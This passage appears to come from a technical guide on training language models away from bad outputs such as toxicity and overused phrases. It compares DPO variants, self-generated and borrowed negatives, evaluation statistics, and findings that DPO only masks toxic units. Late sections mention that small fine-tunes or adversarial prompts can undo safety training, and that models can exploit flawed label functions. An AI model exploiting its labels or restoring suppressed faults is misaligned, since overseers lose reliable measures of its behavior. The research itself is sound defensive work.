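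The penalty can work against removing a fault. When the total has fallen, it makes unlikely tokens in both replies more likely, including insults that training has just suppressed. The effect is smaller in the negative reply because the penalty weights each reply by its per-token probability. However, Im and colleagues were improving general helpfulness and did not measure whether particular bad words came back.

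### Pushing less on some negatives

Another approach is to weaken the pushes that cause squeezing, which are those against outputs that are already very unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the negative's part of the DPO loss by a gate:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 · (s − 0.10)))

where s is the negative's per-token probability. The 15-token toxic reply in the example starts at s = 0.135, which gives a gate of 0.85. Once its log-probability has fallen from −30 to −45, s is 0.050 and the gate is 0.08, so the loss almost stops pushing it down.

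The gate also preserves the push on the positive. With β = 0.1, DPO's push on the positive almost vanishes once the negative's log-probability has fallen by 50, even if the positive's hasn't changed. A gate of 0.08 scales that fall down to 4 in the loss, which leaves the push at about 40% of its maximum.

Mouiche and Bahi tested the gate on Pythia-410M, a small language model, with human preference data. The table shows changes in log-probability during training. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap.

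| Method | Gap between positive and negative | Positives | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| DPO with the gate | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

The gate prevented most of the collateral damage, but it also lowered the log-probability of the negatives by less than plain DPO did, 7.3 instead of 26.4. A fall of 7.3 still makes a reply about 1,500 times less likely, which is plenty. On LLaMA-7B, however, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the negatives by only 0.9, and with the gate it rose by 0.1. Mouiche and Bahi count small changes in the negatives as a success, but this would be a failure for a developer trying to remove those outputs.

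Language-model judges preferred the gated models' answers 52% to 69% of the time, but each comparison used only 30 prompts. The paper includes no human ratings or standard benchmarks.

SLIME's floor is a stronger version of the same idea, because it pushes rejected tokens back up when they become too unlikely. At the default settings, the formulas imply that this upward push outweighs the contrastive push once a rejected token's probability drops below about 1.6%. Afanasyev and Iov introduced the floor because rejected replies often contain correct grammar and partly sound reasoning. But it doesn't distinguish these from the fault itself, so it would protect an insult as much as a harmless word like "the". A floor like this therefore suits training for general quality better than training against a specific bad word.

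GAW-PO tries to tell the harmless tokens in a rejected reply from the harmful ones. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may contain several correct calculations, and DPO penalizes them along with the mistake. For each rejected token, Dutulescu and colleagues compute the gradient that would make the token more likely. They compare it with the gradient for the positive in the same pair and with the average gradient for all positives in the data. If it points in a similar direction to either one, penalizing the token would also weaken good replies, so the token gets a lower weight:

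w = 1 / (1 + exp(s / s_max))

Here, s is the larger of the two dot products, and s_max is the largest absolute value of s in the reply. The weights therefore run from 0.27 for the most helpful tokens to 0.73 for the most harmful. Even the worst token gets a weaker push than in DPO, where every weight is 1. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so the benefit does not come only from pushing less.

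At the usual β of 0.1, the gain was modest. The average over the 11 tests was 39.86 before preference training, 41.02 after DPO and 41.99 with the weights. Most of the gain came from reasoning and coding, while the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 31.5 before training to 29.8. The difference was larger at β = 0.002, where DPO had collapsed but the weighted version averaged 47.8, higher than DPO's best result at any β.

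This suggests that penalizing useful tokens causes much of the damage from aggressive DPO training. The tests measured ability but not whether any fault became rarer. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but a developer can reuse them for every run on the same data.

### Training away overused phrases

Overused phrases are a convenient fault for testing these ideas, because a program can find them and their exact position. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built an automatic pipeline to remove them:

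1. The model writes 2,000 pieces of fiction, and a program compares its word and phrase frequencies with those in human writing. Gemma-3-12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do.
2. The most overused words and phrases go on a list of banned patterns.
3. The model writes again. Whenever a banned pattern appears, the software goes back to the pattern's first token, lowers its probability and samples again.
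4. The software records the text up to that point, the rejected token and several plausible alternatives. After "Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" and "Freya".
5. The model trains on these records so that it avoids the patterns by itself.

The third step removes every banned phrase without any training, and writing quality did not decline. But the repeated backtracking slowed generation by 69% to 96% with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns, so the team also trained the model.

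Final token preference optimization (FTPO) uses a training loss with three parts. The first is a preference term that raises the logits of the alternatives relative to the rejected token. Its weight shrinks as an alternative's lead grows and reaches zero once the lead equals a margin, by default 2. The second part penalizes changes in the logits of the rejected token and the alternatives, but only beyond a set distance from their original values. The third penalizes any change in the logits of all other tokens.

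If "Elara" becomes less likely, the probabilities of other names must rise. A penalty on changes in probability would resist this, but FTPO's penalty on changes in logits does not. If only the logit of "Elara" fell, every other token would gain in proportion to its old probability, which is the target that Zhang and colleagues defined for targeted negative training. FTPO departs from that target by also raising the logits of the alternatives.

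Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with DPO on the same single-token pairs. The table shows their results for Gemma-3-12B with the shortest and longest lists they tried on that model. Language models graded the writing. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Training | Banned phrases removed (%) | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of words | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
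|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 59.0 | 88.8 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4 | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 55.9 | 87.6 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 59.2 | 88.9 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0 | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 54.1 | 84.7 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4 | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 57.1 | 86.4 |

FTPO removed more of the phrases and did much less damage. The difference was greatest in long stories, where repetition can build up. The general knowledge score fell by three points with the shorter list but not with the longer one. Since a longer list should do more harm, the drop may be partly due to chance.

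The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, because training with both methods continued until the model preferred the right token in 85% of the pairs, and the DPO model's writing quality began to fall sharply at about 40%. Stopping earlier would have done less damage, but presumably it would also have removed fewer phrases. Raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the damage but also reduced the suppression of banned phrases by 15.9%.

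Changing FTPO's own settings, in a separate set of runs on the same model, exposed the trade-off directly:

| Setting | Banned phrases removed (%) | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.5 | 67.9 |
| Margin of 16 instead of 2 | 98.2 | 19.6 |
| No restraint on the rejected token and alternatives | 94.5 | 39.7 |
| Restraint on them eight times as strong | 55.9 | 69.7 |

The model lost most of its writing ability when the last 15% of the phrases were removed. The margin had the largest effect, which would make sense if most of the damage comes from training that continues after the alternatives are already more likely than the bad outputs. A developer tuning a contrastive loss should therefore plot the rate of bad outputs against a measure of quality at several margins or weights, and stop where quality starts to fall quickly.

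Training removed 89% of Mistral-Small's banned phrases with no loss of quality, but Llama-3.3-70B began to repeat itself. The team had to train just its final layer, and only 66% of the phrases disappeared.

Paech and colleagues tested only creative writing and leave toxic text to future work. The method could plausibly work for slurs, because a program can also find those and they usually have harmless alternatives at the same position. It is less suited to replies that are harmful as a whole but contain no single bad word, because there would be no particular token to reject.

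## Own, borrowed and outdated negatives, and repeated rounds

Negatives are sometimes easier to get from other sources than from the model being trained, because people may already have labelled thousands of bad replies from those sources. The model's own samples also go out of date as training changes it. Samples from the current model are called on-policy, and samples from a person, another model or an older checkpoint are called off-policy.

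### Why borrowed negatives might do little

Suppose a model insults users in 1% of its replies, and a developer borrows threats that the model would write once in a billion replies. Making the insults a thousand times less likely lowers the rate of bad replies from 1% to 0.001%. Doing the same to the threats lowers it by about one in a billion. If the probabilities of the positives don't change, the DPO loss falls by the same amount in both cases, because it depends only on how far the log-probabilities have moved since the start of training. So the loss can fall as if training had worked, even when users would notice no difference.

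The argument is incomplete. A model uses the same parameters for all text, so training against a borrowed insult may also make its own insults less likely. CRINGE's first round used only text that people had labelled, yet it greatly raised the share of safe replies. The good examples in the same data probably account for part of that gain.

How well the effect carries over seems to depend on whether the model might have produced something similar. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions, which come with wrong answers. Plausible wrong answers had more influence than others, and training on correct answers alone barely made the plausible wrong ones less likely.

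### Fixed pairs against fresh ones

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that differ in whether they draw new samples during training and whether they lower the probability of bad replies or only raise that of good ones. It tested them on small artificial problems, language-model tasks with a simple known goal, and ordinary preference data with models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters.

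In two of the artificial tasks, the goal was to write the shortest possible reply. In the first, the training pairs resembled what the starting model wrote. In the second, the team truncated 95% of the replies in the data to random, mostly short lengths, so few resembled the model's own. For the on-policy version of DPO, the team repeatedly sampled replies from the current model, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the resulting pairs.

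| Method | Length, similar data | Hours | Length, mismatched data | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed pairs | 1.0 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 0.12 |
| DPO, fresh pairs | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| PPO | 20.5 | 4.84 | 15.8 | 7.26 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 65.5 | 15.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |

With similar data, fixed pairs led to the same result as fresh ones but took three times as long. With mismatched data, DPO on fixed pairs stopped improving early, at an average length of 11.8, although results varied widely between runs. Reward-weighted regression trains on the model's own samples and gives better ones more weight, but never trains against the worse ones. It was slow and did worse than DPO on fresh pairs, so fresh samples alone were not enough to match DPO.

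These tasks exaggerate the value of fresh samples, because the starting model almost never wrote the best replies. When Tajwar and colleagues instead rewarded replies close to the average length in the data, fresh samples made little difference. A developer removing an occasional fault may be closer to this second case, since most of the model's replies are already acceptable.

Samples also don't have to be completely fresh. The team varied how many replies PPO drew before each round of updates, and found that drawing fewer replies more often shortened them faster. But when they fine-tuned on the best of several samples, two updates per sample worked better than one, though many more could do harm. PPO tolerated eight updates per sample, probably because it ignores samples whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them.

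Borrowed pairs can have an advantage. When a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO on pairs of its own replies, both replies became less likely. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs from various other models, the positives became more likely and the negatives less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the larger model and to greater differences between the replies in each pair. A model's own negatives can also do harm, as in the refusal experiment.

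### Scripted failures in a counselling model

In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) tested scripted negatives on language models acting as counsellors. In motivational interviewing, a counselling style for changing habits such as drinking, clients often argue against change. A counsellor can fail by confronting them, for example with a lecture, or by giving in and dropping the goal. The team wanted models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to avoid both failures.

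Another language model wrote scripted negatives by playing a flawed counsellor. DPO on these alone raised the probability of the positive relative to the negative in nearly 80% of the training pairs, but the model's replies hardly changed. A judge model compared the trained model's replies with the original model's in 142 test conversations. The trained model won 48% of comparisons on goal persistence (keeping the client's goal in view) and 54% on attunement (respecting the client's position and freedom to choose). Neither result was clearly different from 50%. When the training data included the model's own confrontational replies, it won 40% on goal persistence and 61% on attunement.

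Chen and colleagues conclude that only training against the model's own failures changed what it wrote, but stronger training could explain some or all of the difference between those failures and scripted negatives. The scores for scripted negatives are identical to those of a pilot run with one pass through the data instead of three, half the learning rate and a different β. Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the pilot's lack of effect to too small an update.

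Another of their results is better evidence because the training settings were the same. Qwen3-8B confronted the client in 35% of its sampled replies and capitulated in only 8.5%. Training it on 527 pairs with confrontational negatives changed both scores, while training it on 499 pairs with capitulating negatives changed neither. Many of the capitulating negatives were probably scripted, since only about 150 of the 1,808 replies sampled from Qwen3-8B capitulated. This fits the argument that making a model's rare outputs even less likely achieves little, though the two faults also differ in other ways.

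The team then varied the mix of the two faults among the negatives:

| Share of confrontational negatives | Goal persistence, win rate (%) | Attunement, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| 25% | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| 50% | 42.3 | 57.7 |
| 75% | 40.8 | 59.5 |
| 100% | 40.0 | 60.7 |

Attunement rose only as goal persistence fell. Neighbouring rows differ by less than the margin of error, but the overall trend is clear. With only confrontational negatives, goal persistence also fell in the other two models, but attunement rose in just one of them.

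Attunement can improve without a clear loss of goal persistence. Adding one sentence of instructions to the prompt, with no training, raised attunement to 81% and left goal persistence at 45%, which was not a statistically clear loss. Training against confrontational replies is probably a problem because those replies also keep the conversation on the client's goal. It made the model less pushy in general, and phrases such as "have you considered" appeared in 22.1% of its replies instead of 31.0%. A contrastive loss can remove useful behavior that appears in a model's own bad outputs along with the failures.

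The judge is a weak point, particularly for goal persistence. Three people with counselling training often disagreed when scoring single replies for goal persistence. But when they compared replies directly, their majority agreed with the judge 76% of the time on goal persistence and 71% on attunement.

### Borrowed text with marked words

Zhang and colleagues, who developed targeted negative training, also compared the two sources. They trained T5-base either on its own replies, with the toxic words marked, or on online comments in which people had marked the toxic words. With every loss they tried, training on the model's own replies reduced toxicity with less change to its other output. They attribute this to the fact that the model's own replies concentrate training on the contexts it is most likely to produce.

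The test may have favored the model's own replies somewhat, because the classifier that marked their toxic words also scored the results. The targeted losses still did better than unlikelihood and reversed likelihood on the borrowed comments, so a developer who only has borrowed text can limit the side effects by using a targeted loss.

### How a second round works

The usual remedy for outdated negatives is to repeat the whole cycle. Adolphs and colleagues did this for CRINGE in four steps:

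1. Train the model on good and bad text that people have labelled.
2. Sample new replies to the original training prompts.
3. Label them with a classifier trained on the same human labels.
4. Add the new replies to the old data and train again.

They ran two rounds, and the second improved safety greatly, as described earlier, but helped less on other tasks. On a test of whether replies contradict the conversation so far, the share without contradictions rose from 95.3% to 96.5%. In open-ended conversation with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, overlap with human replies rose from 17.5 to 18.0 on the main test set but fell from 18.4 to 17.8 on topics absent from training. The team suggests that overfitting may explain the drop.

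CRINGE's first round used only borrowed text, so its second round both introduced the model's own negatives and updated the data. CLICK is a cleaner test of updating because both of its rounds used the model's own replies. Zheng and colleagues repeated the procedure, starting from the trained model. Toxicity is again the chance that at least one of 25 replies is toxic.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity of replies | Diversity |
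|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0.450 | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| CLICK, one round | 0.084 | 6.48 | 0.49 |
| CLICK, two rounds | 0.056 | 7.71 | 0.47 |

The second round cut the remaining toxicity by a third, which chance would not easily explain with about 1,300 test prompts. But it raised perplexity about as much as the first round had, while reducing toxicity by less than a tenth as much. A developer might still accept that trade-off if the fault is serious.

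### Why later rounds achieve less

The first reason is that less of the fault remains. After CLICK's first round, toxicity could fall by at most another 0.084, so a second round that cut it by the same proportion would still have removed much less.

Negatives also become scarce, so the developer has to draw many more samples or train a separate model to search for them.

Each round can do as much new damage as the last. CLICK's hinge loss requires a margin of 20 on every new pair, however far the model has already moved. DPO also has this problem if the developer replaces the reference model with the latest checkpoint each round. It then restrains only the movement within a round, so the model can end up much further from the original than it would in a single round with the same β.

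Label errors build up as well. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 replies are toxic, and the classifier consistently misses 45 of them because they are insulting in a polite way. If each round removes 80% of the toxic replies that the classifier can detect and leaves the others alone, the numbers change like this:

| Rounds completed | Toxic replies detected | Toxic replies missed | Share of toxic replies missed |
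|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205 | 45 | 18% |
| 1 | 41 | 45 | 52% |
| 2 | 8 | 45 | 85% |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 96% |

Toxicity has fallen by 81%, although the classifier shows a drop of 99%. In practice, the drop could be even smaller, because toxic replies that the classifier misses can also serve as positives. With each successful round, false alarms make up a larger share of the negatives, so training increasingly suppresses whatever the classifier wrongly flags as toxic.

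CRINGE keeps its old data, so early labelling mistakes stay in the training set while new ones accumulate. Discarding old pairs would remove those mistakes but would not remove a bias that the classifier repeats every round. Having people label a sample of replies between rounds would help reveal such a bias.

### Continuous sampling and training on wrong answers alone

Reinforcement learning renews its samples the most, drawing new ones throughout training. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the positive and negative parts of reinforcement learning in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by training some models only on their own correct answers and others only on their own wrong ones.

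The researchers trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 mathematics problems. In each round, they sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems from the current model, then updated it. They measured how often at least one of k attempts at a problem was correct, for k up to 256 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and up to 64 with Qwen3-4B.

Training only on wrong answers improved both models at nearly every number of attempts, although it never directly reinforced a correct answer. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B solved 94.0% of the test problems from the same collection on the first attempt and 98.0% within 64 attempts. GRPO, which used both kinds of answer, reached 93.9% and 98.2%. Training only on correct answers did not improve Qwen3-4B. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first-attempt score, but with more than eight attempts the model did worse than it had before training, because its answers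 had become too similar.

This may seem surprising after the failures of reversed likelihood, which also uses only negatives and can quickly ruin a model. Continuous sampling makes an important difference. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the push against a wrong token with probability p is proportional to

p(1 − p)

This push has a strength of 0.21 for a token with probability 0.30 and about 0.001 for one with probability 0.001. Reversed likelihood on a fixed negative would push against the same tokens with strengths of 0.70 and 0.999. Once a model stops writing a mistake, it is no longer trained against it, whereas a fixed data set contains the mistake throughout training. Weak pushes against unlikely tokens should also cause less of the squeezing described earlier, which may help explain why the answers stayed varied.

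The result depends on what the model already knows, because making a wrong step less likely helps only if the next most likely steps are better. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as refining existing knowledge. Qwen3-4B could solve 94.5% of the test problems on the first attempt in its "thinking" mode, which the experiment switched off, so training mostly recovered an ability the model already had. Correct answers were still useful, since a version that kept them in training but gave more weight to the wrong ones did better overall than PPO and GRPO.

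Solutions that end in a wrong answer can also contain good reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B to imitate long solutions of this kind. The fine-tuned model outperformed the standard instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on a difficult mathematics competition, and scored 5% to 10% below a model trained on correct solutions. Much of the gain probably came from learning to check its work and try other approaches. Training against whole wrong solutions would discourage these habits.

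More recent work examines which wrong answers to use. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning and uses those as negatives. It also cites a 2026 study by Tian and colleagues that found training directly on wrong reasoning can improve performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Because the positive and negative parts of GRPO have opposing effects, as described earlier, training on one part alone may not show what that part does when both are present.

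It is unclear whether training only on negatives would work as well for toxicity as for mathematics. If 1 in 200 replies were toxic, a batch of 8,192 would contain about 41 negatives, and the developer would have generated and labelled the other replies without using them. Negatives are much easier to find in mathematics, because models often make mistakes and a program can check the answers.

### Choosing between them

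Fixed borrowed pairs make sense when labels are expensive or only people can judge the fault. Before using them, a developer should compute how likely the model is to write the negatives, or sample its replies and check them for similar faults. If the model rarely produces such faults, training may lower the loss and change little else.

If a classifier can detect the fault in at least a few percent of replies, one round of training on the model's own samples is the best-supported starting point. It requires sampling and labelling only once, and CLICK's first round achieved most of the total reduction. A second round is worth trying if bad replies are still common enough to find and people confirm that most of the new negatives are bad.

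Continuous sampling suits faults that are common and can be checked reliably by a program, such as wrong answers in mathematics. It requires an automatic label function, because people can't label thousands of replies between updates. A flawed label function is also riskier with continuous sampling, since the model can learn to exploit the errors before anyone has looked at the samples. Running DPO in several short rounds is a reasonable compromise. It lets the developer inspect the data between rounds, and in the experiments by Tajwar and colleagues, DPO with fresh pairs was faster and more effective than PPO on the length tasks.

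## Checking that the bad outputs have become less likely

The direct way to test whether bad outputs have become rarer is to sample new replies from the model before and after training, with the same prompts and settings, and compare how many are bad. The training loss can't show this because it is computed only on the replies in the training pairs.

### From "at least one in 25" to a rate per reply

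Zheng and colleagues scored toxicity as the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25. If all prompts were equally risky, the score of 0.450 after fine-tuning on clean data would mean that 2.4% of replies were toxic, and CLICK's score of 0.084 would mean 0.35%. But some prompts are much riskier than others, and very different rates can lead to the same score, as in these invented cases:

| Toxic replies to each prompt | Score | Average rate per reply |
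|---|---|---|
| 2.4% for every prompt | 0.45 | 2.4% |
| 8.8% for half the prompts, none for the rest | 0.45 | 4.4% |
| 100% for 45% of the prompts, none for the rest | 0.45 | 45% |
| 50% for a tenth of the prompts, none for the rest | 0.10 | 5% |

The last case has a much better score than the first, but its average rate of bad replies is twice as high. Training could therefore look successful if it stopped bad replies to the mildly risky prompts but made them more common for the worst prompts. A developer can catch this by recording how many of the 25 replies to each prompt are bad. The total gives the average rate, and the counts for individual prompts show whether a few prompts produce most of the bad replies.

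The label function's errors matter more as the fault becomes rarer. Suppose the label function is a classifier that catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If it flags 1.2% of all replies, the true rate of bad replies is (0.012 − 0.010) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.2%. If the false alarm rate is instead 1.1%, the true rate is about 0.1%. At such low rates, people should read all the flagged replies and count the ones that are actually bad. They should also read a random sample of the replies that passed, since the classifier may be missing a whole type of fault.

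### What a test with no bad replies can prove

Suppose a developer samples 3,000 replies and finds no bad ones. If the true rate were 0.1%, this would happen with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could be anywhere below that. In general, n clean samples give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, so showing that fewer than one in a million replies are bad takes about 3 million clean samples.

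Zhao and colleagues point out that a widely used model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million fault is a serious risk. Over a billion queries, a rate of 0.1% would produce a million bad replies. Importance weighting, which Angell and colleagues used with steered models, can estimate the rate of such rare faults from far fewer samples.

The bound also depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose 2% of the prompts that users write reliably trigger the fault. A test with 100 random prompts and 30 replies to each would miss every risky prompt 13% of the time, whereas 3,000 different prompts with one reply each would almost certainly include some. Spreading the samples over as many prompts as possible gives the best estimate of the average rate. Repeated samples of one prompt help measure how risky that prompt is.

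When a test finds only a few bad replies, the usual formula for the margin of error works badly. For 2 bad replies in 1,000, it gives a range from −0.08% to 0.48%, but a rate can't be negative. In their larger RePULSe experiments, Zhao and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results, with replacement, to see how much the estimate varies. If the test includes several replies per prompt, the developer should resample whole prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. Bootstrapping fails when the test finds no bad replies, because every resample then contains none either, but the 3/n bound still works.

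### Patterns in the training logs

Sampling is expensive, so developers usually watch log-probabilities during training and sample only at some checkpoints. The gap between positives and negatives is the most common measure, but it can grow while both become less likely. A developer should log four averages separately, on prompts that are not in the training data:

- the log-probability of the positives
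- the log-probability of the negatives
- the log-probability of good replies to prompts unrelated to the fault
- the log-probability of the model's own most likely next tokens

This table gives invented changes since the start of training. The gap has grown by 8 in every row, so with β = 0.1 the DPO loss on such a pair would be 0.37 in every row.

| Pattern | Positives | Negatives | Unrelated good replies | Top choices |
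|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +1 | −7 | −1 | 0 |
| No suppression | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Displacement | −5 | −13 | −1 | +1 |
| Collapse | −12 | −20 | −25 | +6 |

In the second row, the model has learned to write the positives but is as likely as before to write the negatives. In the third row, probability has moved to outputs that aren't in the log. The last row shows severe squeezing.

Real runs can come close to the extremes. When Mouiche and Bahi trained Pythia-410M with plain DPO, the log-probability of the model's top choices rose by 5.85, while positives, negatives and unrelated replies all fell by more than 10. They also tried two variants, and a developer who logged only the gap between positives and negatives would have slightly preferred the first, even though it made positives and unrelated replies much less likely. That variant used the remedy that Ren and Sutherland had tested,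 fine-tuning on the negatives as well as the positives before DPO. The gap grew by 8.9, but positives fell by 12.2 and unrelated replies by 20.3. The second variant, Cal-DPO, pulls the reward that DPO implies for each reply toward a fixed target. Its gap grew by 7.8, while positives rose by 1.0 and unrelated replies fell by only 3.0.

Reply length matters here too, since the same fall in log-probability is much milder when it is spread over more tokens.

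The logs also don't show whether displacement is harmless or harmful. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the log-probability of the positives fell both in the DPO run that more than halved Llama's refusals and in the filtered run that increased them. So when the log-probability of the positives starts to fall, the developer should sample from that checkpoint and read the replies. Checking several checkpoints also helps, because a fault can appear and then disappear during training, as "Yes" did in the one-token experiment.

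### Judges, prompts and decoding settings

Training teaches a model to avoid what the label function detects, so evaluating it with the same label function will probably overstate the improvement, as it may have done for CLICK.

Two experiments with DPO give an idea of how much the choice of judge matters. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model, on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. They tested it on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text and scored the results with Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, a drop of 54%. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment with a different detector, Detoxify, and the score fell from 0.545 to 0.210, a drop of 61%.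 The original model's score differed between the detectors, but training cut the score by more than half on both. Neither detector had been used to label the training pairs.

Two judges that learned from similar data can share blind spots, as Wang and Song found with the four language models they tested. People are therefore the most useful second judge. To compare CLICK with each other method, Zheng and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each pair of replies to 100 random prompts. Random pairs are an inefficient way to test for a rare fault. If each model misbehaves in 1% of its replies, about 98% of pairs contain no bad reply. It would be better to show people the replies that either detector flagged, mixed with some that neither did, without revealing which model wrote them.

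The experiment by Lee and colleagues also shows why a test should look for near-synonyms of the banned content and use realistic decoding settings. Given the text "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was a swear word. After DPO, it was the harmless "work", but the swear word was still third most likely and "trash" was fourth. Greedy decoding would never choose either word at that point, but plain sampling sometimes would. A test that searched only for the swear word would miss "trash".

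If the bad outputs are a list of overused phrases, a developer can repeat the frequency comparison from Antislop on the trained model. This would show, for example, whether another name had replaced "Elara".

Test prompts should come from a different source than the training prompts. Lee and colleagues built their training pairs from Wikipedia sentences and tested on a separate collection of provocative prompts, so the fall in toxicity is good evidence that the effect extends beyond the training prompts. The test should also include ordinary prompts, to check that the model still answers them, and harmless prompts about sensitive subjects or minority groups, because the model may have learned to avoid these topics.

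### Whether the other replies are still good

A model that gave every user the same polite sentence would have a toxicity rate of zero. GeDi, one of the methods that Zheng and colleagues compared with CLICK, moved in that direction. It adjusts each next-token probability using two extra models, one trained on toxic text and the other on harmless text. GeDi lowered the toxicity score from 0.450 to 0.187, but the diversity score also fell, from 0.40 to 0.14, so its replies to a given prompt must have been very similar.

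High diversity can be a bad sign, because odd text also contains many different word sequences. When Zheng and colleagues paired each negative with the least likely positive, diversity rose to 0.52, the highest score in the comparison, but perplexity also rose. A developer should therefore check diversity and perplexity together.

Measures of general quality can also disagree. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, DPO more than doubled Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text, but the word overlap between the model's continuations and the real ones fell only from 0.225 to 0.221. Neither measure covers abilities such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, so a developer also needs standard tests of whatever people use the model for. Comparing the model's scores on these tests just before and after contrastive training shows how much of any loss that stage caused.

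### Gone, or only less active

A model that passes all of these tests may still be able to produce the bad outputs. Lee and colleagues looked for this ability inside GPT-2. Each of its 24 layers has a block of 4,096 units, often called neurons. Each unit has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The more closely the model's hidden state matches the key, the more active the unit becomes. The unit then adds its value, multiplied by its activity, to the hidden state, which makes some words more likely and others less likely.

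"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" looks for the units involved in toxicity by training a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from GPT-2's hidden states, which it did with 94% accuracy. The paper then picks out the 128 units whose value vectors point most nearly in the same direction as the classifier's weights. The top units' vectors mostly promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final hidden state lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirms that the vector contributes to toxicity.

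DPO left the toxic units almost unchanged. It changed all of the model's weights only slightly, but together the changes shifted the hidden state away from the toxic units' keys, which made those units less active. As a simplified example, suppose a unit's key is (2, 1) and its activity is the dot product of the key and the hidden state. With a hidden state of (1, 0), the activity is 2. If training shifts the hidden state to (0.3, −0.4), the activity falls to 0.2, although the unit is unchanged.

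Multiplying the key by 10 would bring the activity in this example back to 2. Lee and colleagues did this with the keys of the seven most toxic units, out of about 98,000 in the model. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and perplexity stayed the same. They conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text but did not remove it.

Yang and colleagues found that reduced activity in toxic units explains only a small part of DPO's effect. They took four original models, with 355 million to 8 billion parameters, and set the activity of each model's 256 most toxic units to its average level after DPO. If reduced activity in these units were the main cause of the improvement, this change should have lowered toxicity nearly as much as DPO did.

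| Model | Original | Toxic units set to DPO levels | DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16% |

Most of the effect came from tiny changes in a very large number of units. Some that pushed toward toxicity became less active, and others that pushed away from it became more active. In each model, just over half the units shifted away from toxicity and the rest shifted toward it, leaving a small net improvement. When Yang and colleagues copied only the helpful shifts into the original models, toxicity fell about as far as with DPO, and further in GPT-2 and Mistral.

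The two studies are compatible. Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic units are enough to bring toxicity back, and Yang and colleagues showed that quieting those units is not the main way DPO reduces it. But strengthening seven toxic units tenfold is a drastic change that might make the original GPT-2 more toxic too. The experiment shows that the units still work, but it is weaker evidence of how easily toxicity would return in normal use.

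Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring them back. They infer this from how thinly the changes are spread. Their method also represents toxicity as a single direction in the hidden state. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many units reduced toxicity along one direction and increased it along another.

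Both teams think the changes are small because DPO limits how far the model can move from its reference. A loss with a weaker limit might remove more of the ability but would probably do more damage elsewhere. Neither study tested a hinge loss like CLICK's. Both used toxic negatives that a classifier had steered GPT-2 into writing, so their results may not hold for ordinary self-generated negatives.

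A developer can test how robust the change is without studying individual units, either by attacking the model with prompts designed to bring the fault back or by fine-tuning a copy on a small amount of new data and measuring how quickly the bad-output rate rises. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 100 examples were enough to undo safety training. The fine-tuning test matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them. If users can only send prompts, the bad-output rates under ordinary and adversarial use matter more than what remains of the fault in the weights.

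### When the model stops mentioning the fault

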